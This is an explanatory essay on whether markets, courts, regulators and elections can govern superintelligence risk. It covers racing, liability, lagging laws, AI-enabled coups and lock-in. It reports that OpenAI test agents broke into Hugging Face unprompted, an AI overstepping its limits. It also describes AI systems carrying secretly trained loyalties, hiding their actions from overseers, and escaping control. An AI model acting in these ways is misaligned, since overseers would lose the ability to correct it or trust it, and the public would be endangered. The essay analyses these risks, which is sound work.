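# Can ordinary democratic and market governance manage the risk from superintelligence?

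## What ordinary governance tools are and what they would have to do

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has shown that such a system exists, but some AI researchers think that building one could lead to human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. People disagree about whether democratic and market societies can manage this risk with the institutions they already have. Some think markets, courts, regulators and elections are too slow and too weak. Others think these institutions, suitably adapted, are the best available, and that the powers needed to forbid the technology would themselves be dangerous.

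The ordinary tools are competition, contracts, insurance, liability, disclosure rules, licensing, regulators, courts, elections and routine diplomacy. Exceptional tools, such as a moratorium or a treaty ban with inspections, halt or forbid a whole line of technology. Both kinds would have to act mainly on frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

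Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors. Some writers use the term only for "full" RSI, in which no human takes part. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a developer hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and the one after that arrives sooner still. Each cycle leaves less time to check a model before it helps build another.

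### Three risks

In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. In July 2026, test agents at OpenAI broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to, though people did regain control. In catastrophic misuse, a system obeys a user who asks for a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. In a seizure of power, a government, company or faction uses an obedient system to escape every check on its own authority. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the example in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of an automated drone army, which might carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers may refuse. He doubts that anyone can safely entrust such systems entirely to governments or to companies, presumably including his own.

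A tool that works against one of these risks may do nothing about another, or make it worse. Criminal law can deter a would-be poisoner, but it would not deter an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, so the law has to influence the developer beforehand. An agency with the power to shut down any AI project would reduce both misuse and loss of control, but it would also give anyone who wanted to seize power a reason to take over the agency.

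### How the ordinary tools change behaviour

Competition and contracts work through price. A firm whose product fails loses customers, and a careful buyer can write safety terms into the contract. Insurance turns a remote chance of loss into a yearly bill. If the insurer charges less for a factory with sprinklers, the owner has a reason to install them before any fire. But prices leave out externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as a passer-by who is hit by a falling crane and had no contract with the builder.

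Damages make the firm bear that outsider's loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. A firm that expects to pay for its negligence will therefore take any precaution for which B < P × L. This reasoning fails once the loss exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose a precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society, but only $500 million to a firm with $500 billion in assets, because the firm can lose no more than those assets. Lawyers call a firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause judgment-proof.

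Disclosure rules require a firm to publish what it knows, but they don't prohibit anything. They leave customers, investors, journalists and legislators to act on the information. Amodei says Anthropic favoured such rules at first because nobody in 2023 or 2024 could say what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have required useless paperwork while missing the real danger. He now wants something closer to licensing.

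A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it. For AI, a common way to decide who must apply for a licence is a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training above which the rule applies. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above such a threshold for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model's release.

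Inspection supplies the facts that a licence depends on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at working power plants, where they see the logbooks and the control room as well as the operator's reports. The equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an independent examiner who works inside a company with about the same access as an employee.

Voters influence the people who write these rules, since a legislator who ignores a danger that voters care about may lose their seat. Courts enforce contracts, award damages and strike down orders that exceed a regulator's powers. States use routine diplomacy to extend the arrangement across borders by exchanging promises.

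Exceptional tools, such as a blanket ban, do not require a regulator to judge individual systems. An aviation regulator uses an ordinary tool when it grounds one type of aircraft that it has judged unsafe, whereas a ban on powered flight would require no judgment about any particular aircraft. This makes a ban attractive when nobody can tell in advance which systems are safe, but it also means losing every safe system. A ban also has to hold everywhere, because a single defector gains whatever the others gave up. It therefore depends on verification, which means checking that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word.

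### Five tests

Because these tools differ so much, they are compared here using five common tests, drawn from the arguments on both sides and not from any statute or treaty. People who doubt ordinary institutions mostly emphasize the first four, and people who fear a state that is too powerful emphasize the last.

- Notice: does the tool detect danger in time? The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. Doctors' reports to a national database of side effects then revealed cases of bowel obstruction in infants, and in July 1999 federal health officials advised doctors to suspend its use.
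- Stop: can it halt the danger before harm? An airliner of a new design may not carry paying passengers until a regulator has certified it. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the test can be failed by an institution with all the necessary powers. Regulators certified it, and they grounded it in March 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people.
- Reach: does it bind every capable developer? Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty also restricts trade with states outside it, so a manufacturer had little to gain by moving.
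- Pace: does it act as quickly as the technology changes? The World Health Organization recommends new strains for influenza vaccines twice a year, and regulators approve the updated vaccine without a fresh round of full clinical trials.
- Restraint: does it stay accountable itself? Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave ministers emergency powers, required the House of Commons to vote every six months on keeping them, and set most of them to lapse after two years.

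No single tool has to pass all five tests. A disclosure rule may give notice of a danger and leave someone else to stop it. But meeting some of the tests makes others harder to meet, because a body that can act within days and reach every developer in the world is hard to hold to account.

### What AI systems could do in late 2026

The best-known measure is the task horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human programmer needs. The estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By May the figure had reached 16 hours. The recent estimates are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus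 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its upper limit.

Critics also dispute what the horizon means. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that success half the time is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unlike most work because a computer can score all of them and mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. The objection is a fair one, since the most striking results do come where a machine can check the answer. In late November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a language that software can verify. If the proof stands, it is an extraordinary feat, but it would not show that the same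 system could run a project whose goals shift from week to week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's records of real internal work, and says that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict.

The fullest evidence on AI's part in AI research concerns Anthropic. The Decoder reports that, by the company's own count, its developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because one person's gain does not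 carry over to the whole company. Arithmetic supports this, since if AI makes half of a job twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes less than twice as fast.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a doubling means two years of baseline progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on abilities and risks that accompanies a new model) reported no sustained doubling. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to internal data, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic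 in October 2026*. METR found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that this model has not met the threshold.

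The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help others to go faster.

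People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them. In a separate METR experiment, six models worked alone on speeding up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The two best achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Human contributors spend about $2,500 for each per cent, so $10,000 would have bought roughly 4 per cent from them. The models tested are older than the ones Anthropic was using in October. An acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but its size is uncertain and full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning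 threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic admits in its own filings that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, which is a poor sign for getting advance warning.

### Two timetables

Forecasters disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive. In 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Mowshowitz interprets METR's findings as showing AI progress several months ahead of that schedule. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

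AI researchers in general have given much later dates. In a 2022 survey, half of the respondents expected artificial general intelligence by 2061, and 90% expected it within 100 years. The term usually means a system that can match people at most or all kinds of intellectual work, so superintelligence would presumably come later. A survey of 2,778 researchers in August 2023 already gave an earlier date, and both surveys came well before METR's report, so many respondents may have changed their estimates since. Naam's data are a reason not to change them much, although he has little data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

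Whether legislation can keep up with AI depends heavily on how fast horizons grow. They rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is two doublings in six months. At that rate, a law that takes three years to pass and come into force would apply to systems with horizons about 4,000 times longer than those its drafters knew. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time is about eight months and horizons would grow roughly twentyfold in three years. Neither number is a forecast, given the doubts about the measure. But a legislature can handle a twentyfold change by amending the law, while a 4,000-fold change would probably leave it regulating the wrong thing.

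Slow institutions can be good enough when they have time to learn. After a plane crash, investigators study what happened, regulators change the rules, manufacturers change the design, and flying becomes safer over decades. Amodei proposes a similar sequence for AI, with disclosure first and binding tests once the evidence shows what to test for. This works if the early failures are survivable and the time between them is longer than the time needed to respond. There would be time for several rounds of this if the 2022 survey's date of 2061 is right, but there might not be time for even one if the AI Futures Project's date is. Amodei worries that AI could go from a toy to something like a nation of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act.

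The arrival date alone does not determine whether ordinary tools are enough, however. Even if superintelligence is distant, institutions that learn by trial and error could fail if they cannot recover from the first serious error. Exceptional tools are not necessarily better if it is near, because they can be slow too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban with inspections of the kind some people want for AI, opened for signature in 1993 after more than a decade of negotiation and came into force in 1997.

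## Why markets and legislatures might fail to prevent a catastrophe

Some people who doubt that ordinary governance can manage the risk from superintelligence are admirers of the market. The economist James Miller (2024), who wrote a free-market textbook, thinks in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* that markets are probably leading humanity towards a superintelligence that nobody can control. There are five main arguments for this kind of pessimism, and each needs its own reply because answering one often doesn't answer the others.

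### Harm that nobody pays for

1. A firm weighs the costs that it expects to bear itself.
2. Most of the cost of an AI catastrophe would fall on people in every country who neither made nor bought the product.
3. No existing authority can charge the firm for that cost.

Therefore firms will take larger risks than the people exposed to them would accept.

Miller uses the example of a bakery. If its noise annoys the neighbors, the baker can offer them free bread, or they can move. If its smoke covers a city, the baker cannot bargain with every resident, but the city government can limit the smoke, which is easier because anyone can measure air quality. If the smoke covers the planet, governments have to agree with one another to limit it. If the harm also arrives decades later, politicians gain little by preventing it. Private owners can do better, since a homeowner whose roof will fail in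 ten years has a reason to fix it even if he sells the house this year. Nobody owns the future of humanity in that way. AI is harder still because people disagree about whether it is dangerous at all.

This disagreement would make even a well-designed tax hard to set. The right tax on a risk is its probability multiplied by the loss. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (Miller, 2023) puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent, which implies at least a 60 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million would set the tax at least 600,000 times lower for the same loss, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

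Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets under democratic government are the best system, even for a future full of advanced AI. Following the economist Ronald Coase, they treat an externality, such as factory smoke, as a failed bargain. If negotiating and enforcing a deal cost nothing, everyone who breathes the smoke would bargain with the polluter until they reached the best level of pollution. In reality these costs are high, but AI may lower them. It may also make harms easier to measure, so that governments can tax them as they tax carbon.

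Goldstein and Salib also argue that externalities won't overwhelm the market as the population grows, because most externalities are local. A driver, for example, creates a risk of a crash only for people nearby. The externalities that reach everyone tend to be beneficial, such as scientific discoveries, which any number of people can use without depleting them.

The claim about local harm is fair for much of what goes wrong with AI today. Bad medical advice from a chatbot, for example, hurts the patient who follows it. But the claim does not cover loss of control, which Goldstein and Salib do not mention in their discussion of externalities. An escaped system could copy itself to computers in any country, and if it were a superintelligence, nobody would be far enough away to be safe. Even if such cases are very rare, they matter because they could account for most of the total harm. Suppose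 999 externalities out of 1,000 are local and do one unit of harm each, while the last is global and does a million units. The global one then accounts for 99.9% of the total.

Bargaining also requires someone to enforce the bargain. A commenter on Miller's essay pointed out that an AI takeover could crush the governments that enforce property rights, making any right to compensation worthless. People would have to strike the deal in advance, as a rule about what developers may build. With billions of people affected, only governments could plausibly negotiate it for them. So the reply supports regulation, which Goldstein and Salib count among the liberal tools, but it gives little reason to expect the market to handle this risk on its own.

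### A race that neither developer wants

1. Each developer gains by going faster than its rival, whatever the rival does.
2. Speed raises the chance of a catastrophe for both.
3. Neither can hold the other to a promise to go slowly.

Therefore both go fast, even if both would rather that neither did.

Miller argues that a firm that slows down risks being overtaken, and a worker who refuses to help is replaced. He concludes that competition could keep everyone working towards superintelligence even if they all knew they were pushing humanity towards extinction and would all give up a lot of money to reduce the risk.

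A model with invented numbers shows when this is true. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The prize for building advanced AI is 100. They split it equally if they make the same choice. Otherwise, the fast one gets 90 and the careful one gets 10. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 6% if only one is fast and 10% if both are fast. Each developer loses 100 in a catastrophe.

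If both are careful, each expects 50 − (0.02 × 100) = 48. If only A is fast, A expects 90 − 6 = 84 and B expects 10 − 6 = 4. If both are fast, each expects 50 − 10 = 40. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 48, 48 | 4, 84 |
| **A fast** | 84, 4 | 40, 40 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by going fast whether B is careful (84 rather than 48) or fast (40 rather than 4). B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 40 each. If both were careful, they would get 48 each, with a fifth of the risk they face when both go fast.

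One reply is that societies often solve problems like this by punishing the behaviour. Going fast is worth 36 to a developer in either case, so any penalty above 36 makes it better to be careful. Fishing quotas work similarly, because a crew is more willing to leave fish in the sea if the other boats have to leave them too. On this view, the race justifies having a regulator but does not justify exceptional tools.

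However, the penalty has to bind both developers. If it binds only A, then A slows down and gets 4, while B gets 84. A one-sided rule would still reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6%. But it would lower A's payoff by 36, so A would lobby hard against it. If A and B are in different countries, no single legislature can impose the penalty on both.

Miller suggests letting AI firms collude, which competition law normally forbids. In the model, a pact to be careful would raise both payoffs from 40 to 48. One commenter objected that each firm would then have a large incentive to defect, and in the model a firm that breaks the pact does raise its payoff to 84. The pact might survive if the firms expected to play many times and each would respond to a betrayal by racing in every later round. If we ignore the possibility that a catastrophe ends the game, a firm would then gain by cheating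 only if it gave the next round less than about 82% of the weight of the present one. This helps little if the winner of one round could use recursive self-improvement to stay ahead for good. Miller also admits that colluding firms might become too powerful, or even try to take over the world.

The 90/10 split is also an assumption, and sometimes the careless firm loses the market. California suspended Cruise's driverless-car permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service the following year, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. If speed causes failures that customers and regulators can see, speed may be worth less than 36, or nothing. But this depends on the failures coming early and being small.

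The model gave developers who fear extinction a loss of only 100, which is no more than the prize. Going fast gains a developer 40 of the prize and adds 4 percentage points to the risk, so if the loss is L, going fast is worth 40 − 0.04L. This is negative if L is above 1,000, so a developer who would lose more than ten times the prize should be careful even if its rival is fast. People who would give up any amount of money to stay alive are presumably in this position, so it is wrong to say that developers who fear extinction must still race. Another commenter on Miller's essay made a similar point, asking why a chief executive who fears for his life would keep paying for more capable systems.

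But much depends on how far they think their own actions affect the risk. If many other firms are racing anyway, a developer may think that its own speed adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and L would then have to exceed 40,000. An employee whose replacement would do the same work adds almost nothing to the risk, so Miller's argument is stronger for employees than for executives. A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals may think that getting ahead lowers the risk, in which case no loss, however large, would persuade it to slow down.

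Ending the race would not deal with the unpriced harm either. Suppose the rest of the world would also lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. Even when both developers are careful, outsiders face an expected loss of 200, twice the value of the whole prize, so a pact that suits both developers could be terrible for everyone else.

### Laws that arrive late

1. AI changes a great deal in the time it takes to pass a law and bring it into force.
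2. A law controls only the dangers that its drafters had in mind.

Therefore the law will usually be aimed at yesterday's systems.

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of legislation moving more slowly than AI. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules later, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. Between March 2023 and May 2026 alone, task horizons grew 240-fold.

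The doublings show how out of date the drafters' picture has become, but a 240-fold increase in capability does not mean 240 times the risk. Risk also depends on what a system tends to do, what it has access to, and how good people's defences are. A model with a 16-hour horizon cannot damage a power grid from a computer with no outside connection, while a much weaker one might if someone gave it the grid's controls. Risk also rises unevenly. If breaking into a certain bank takes a skilled person ten hours, going from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon may make little difference to the bank, but going from eight hours to sixteen may make a lot. The bank can also use the same model to find the weakness and fix it first.

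Laws that name a technical quantity, such as a compute threshold, also go out of date much sooner than laws written in general terms. Nobody has to amend the law of murder when someone invents a new weapon, and Learned Hand's test for negligence, which he wrote for a case about a barge, applies to any precaution.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues that the law will not catch up with AI, even eventually. Technology firms have long invested first and gotten approval later. Veitch thinks AI reverses this order, because firms build it lawfully and it then moves beyond the reach of the law. He calls the result "a-legality", meaning that an act does not fit the categories of legal and illegal at all.

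Veitch's example is the text that companies copy from the internet to train their models. Copyright holders call this theft and the companies call it lawful, but both accept that the law applies and that a court can decide between them. The law does not work the same way on the decisions of an autonomous system trained on that text, because the system is not a legal person and the threat of punishment does not motivate it. Veitch compares applying the law to such a system to reading a criminal statute to a horse. He thinks authoritarian states face the same problem, so tougher governments would not solve it.

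The law has dealt with horses for centuries by requiring their owners to fence the field and pay for damage. AI systems also have developers, and they run on computers that belong to someone. Goldstein and Salib argue that if an AI reliably serves some person, penalties on that person will change what the AI does. For AIs with goals of their own, they propose legal rights and duties that would give the AI a reason to behave well. Veitch thinks this would be as meaningless as giving legal personality to animals. Even if he is right, his argument mostly concerns systems that their owners can no longer control. Before that point, the law can still place requirements on owners, if it is enacted in time.

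In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reason to think that ordinary governance will manage the risk. They expect AI to spread like earlier general-purpose technologies. A new method has no effect on society until someone turns it into a product, people start to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption. Electric motors are a good precedent. American factories waited decades for most of the benefit, which came only when owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. If AI is similar, legislators have to keep up with its use rather than its benchmark scores.

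The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up that answers critics, contrasts two approaches to misuse, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. The paper calls it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one leak defeats it. Resilience means spreading defences across society. If laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, software companies fix flaws quickly and hospitals stock protective equipment, an attacker who gets hold of a powerful model still faces several obstacles. The paper warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to resort to extraordinary measures that are both more onerous and less effective.

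On the evidence of 2026, the claim about slow diffusion still looks reasonable for the economy as a whole. Naam found much shorter horizons in companies' real work than on benchmarks, and Narayanan and Kapoor would predict such a gap between models and useful products. The claim looks much weaker inside the AI companies, because a developer that uses a new model for its own research does not have to find customers or redesign anyone else's factory. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed OpenAI's account of its own research team, says coding agents really took off there this year. METR tentatively found that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems take over its research and engineering.

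That prediction may well be too strong. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools are transforming research jobs but denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff. The small gains in METR's experiment with models working alone give this view some support. Even so, a developer can adopt its own model in weeks, far faster than any legislature acts.

A loss of control can also happen before an AI system is widely adopted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted them. Resilience is a better answer to this risk than slow diffusion, since good security at the target helps against both human and machine intruders. But it is much less clear that such security would work against a superintelligence, which by definition would be better than the defenders at finding weaknesses they had missed.

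### What only the developers know

1. A regulator can act only on a danger that it knows about.
2. Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and telling others may cost them money or time.
3. The law protects much of what they would rather keep to themselves.

Therefore the people with the power to stop a dangerous project will often learn about it too late.

Veitch draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that trade-secret law shields technology companies from public review. Governments also buy surveillance and security systems from these companies, and they do not want the public to know how those systems work. Enforcement is divided among many small agencies, each with its own territory, while a large company can move its operations across borders.

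Competition can push firms to disclose their risks, but only when buyers care about those risks. Economists have long argued that if buyers assume the worst about any firm that keeps quiet, the safest firm gains by publishing its record. The next safest then has to publish too, or buyers will think it is no better than the rest, and so on down the line. A dealer with good used cars invites inspections for the same reason. But a business choosing a coding assistant wants to know whether the code works. The chance that the developer's next model will escape makes almost no difference to the value of that purchase, because the harm would fall on the buyer and everyone else whichever assistant it chose.

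Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and monitor whether people are keeping their agreements. An embedded evaluator could hardly read millions of records of what a company's agents had done, but an AI system could read them and flag the suspicious ones. The evaluator would need a legal right to see the records and would need to trust the AI system, which is a problem if the company under inspection supplies it. Legislatures have created such rights before, even where companies had valuable secrets. Drug companies have to submit their trial data before they can sell a medicine, and nuclear operators have to admit inspectors.

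The law can do a lot to make a developer disclose what it knows, but much less when the developer doesn't know either, as when Anthropic was late to recognise an acceleration in its own research. An inspector with full access might have noticed sooner, or might have missed it in the same data.

### No second attempt

1. Democracies and markets find good policies largely by making mistakes and correcting them.
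2. After a mistake, they can do this only if people survive and still have the power to change course.
3. The first serious mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody in that position.

Therefore these institutions cannot rely on experience to learn how to prevent it.

The problem is worse if persuasive evidence is hard to get in advance. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks that people will probably discover one eventually and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He draws a comparison with the atomic bomb, which Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, said would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew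 the navy's weapons well, but it seemed absurd that two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city.

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue that superintelligence poses an extinction risk. If people today can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so it is a poor guide to what a superintelligence might do. A sufficiently convincing warning would probably lead people to avert the disaster. The most direct proof would be a detailed plan for killing everyone, which sensible people are reluctant to work out or publish. Sceptics can fairly reply that these paradoxes are not evidence of danger, since they would explain the lack of a detailed case whether or not the danger is real.

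Learning from AI failures can greatly reduce the risk of an unrecoverable one, but it comes too late to help with the first. Suppose, for illustration, that there will be ten serious failures, each with a 10% chance of being unrecoverable. If nobody learns anything, the chance of at least one unrecoverable failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the chance that the next is unrecoverable, the total drops to about 19%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the first failure. Resilience helps because it can reduce that first 10%.

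Goldstein and Salib draw the opposite lesson from irreversibility. They value democracy largely because it corrects errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing the best policy in advance. Democracies can also change their own procedures, for example by amending a constitution. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct errors will matter more in the far future, when people will be less sure which policies are good and a bad ruler might stay in power for much longer. They compare present fears to those of Karl Marx, who identified real pressures in early industrial economies but did not foresee how markets and voters would respond to them. A drastic measure to prevent an AI catastrophe could itself be a permanent mistake if it removed the means of reversing it.

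This is a good reason to make emergency powers expire, but it is less convincing as an answer to a sudden loss of control. People who lived through industrialisation could vote for factory laws after they had seen what factories did to them, whereas a sudden loss of control might leave no time to respond. Voters also have to be able to tell that something is going wrong, and they might not if a capable system hid what it was doing.

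Democracies sometimes act before a disaster. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, though no asteroid had ever destroyed a modern city. NASA had found fewer than half of them by the deadline. This was a politically easy case, because no industry stood to lose money from the search and astronomers could point to craters from past impacts.

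## Whether democracy would survive superintelligence

Some people think superintelligence would end democracy even if developers solved the technical problem of control, so that it reliably did what its operator asked. They argue that the operator could then ignore every court, regulator and voter, so the institutions that are supposed to govern superintelligence would not survive its arrival.

### Rulers who need other people

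A president who wants to cancel an election cannot do it alone. Soldiers have to occupy the parliament, police have to arrest the opposition, and officials have to keep collecting taxes. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside and voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited that quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

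Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls this kind of reluctance an implicit guardrail. Staff can also leak evidence of a crime or quit, and an institution stops working if everyone leaves. If AI systems do all the work, these guardrails disappear unless someone builds a replacement. Fisher thinks most soldiers would never fire on civilians. That may be too generous, since Chinese troops did so in Beijing in 1989. But even unreliable guardrails deter coups, because a plotter cannot know in advance who will obey.

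Whoever controls a superintelligence might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. For example, the director of a government laboratory might control the first one and decide to keep it. The legislature could order the director to hand it over, and the president could send the army to seize the data centres, but neither would succeed if the system could defeat the army. It would then matter little whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built the system, since democracy would continue only if the director allowed it.

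One objection is that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and neither its scientists nor its generals took over. But bombs can't arrest people or collect taxes, and thousands of people had to cooperate to build and deliver them. If a government saw the laboratory's power growing and stepped in early, it would stop the director, but whoever led the government would then have the same power.

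The argument is much weaker if no single system is far ahead of the rest. Democracy might survive if many groups controlled advanced AI at every stage, and if no new generation of systems could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Recursive self-improvement would make this harder, because it could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap in capability. Spreading powerful systems widely also gives more people the means for catastrophic misuse.

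*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, the main study of the subject, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. An insider at a developer could train a secret loyalty into systems that the government later buys, so that they appear to obey the law until the day of the coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design and hacking. The study recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones.

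### Rule that never ends

Dictatorships usually decay because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and officials stop believing in the cause. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could prevent this. An institution run by AI could keep an exact digital record of its goals and use many copies of its systems to check that none had drifted from those goals. It might then pursue the same goals for millions of years. Under this kind of stability, called lock-in, nobody could later reverse a mistaken seizure of power.

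Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument assumes a "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest, and that no such institution has ever existed. The important question is how one could arise. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that most of the world's powers might agree to create it. Goldstein and Salib doubt that they would. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect to have another chance, and a permanent settlement would remove that chance. Groups that want a durable bargain can already write a contract, pass a law or amend a constitution, so it is unclear why they would prefer one that AI enforces forever. Regular elections, the separation of powers and individual rights also make it harder for any one body to become dominant.

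This is a good reply to the idea that the world will agree to lock-in, but a coup does not require the world's agreement. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks. No institution has achieved uncontested dominance, partly because every ruler so far has depended on large numbers of people, and AI may change that.

Goldstein and Salib also reply that AI systems may have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders they serve. If the systems have little wealth, they may even want the government to redistribute it. Such conflicts could make it harder for a dictator to rule. But an AI army that bargains with its commander is not under anyone's control, so these conflicts could prevent a seizure of power only if people had already come close to losing control of AI.

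### A government that does not need its citizens

Democracy could also fade without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and economies mostly serve people. People steer them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Governments and economies also depend on people's work, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the public healthy, educated and reasonably content. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

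States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, administrators and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped to make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers had to pay for schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. About 60% of American national income still goes to workers. If AI did nearly all the work, that money would go to the owners of AI, and the government would collect its taxes from them.

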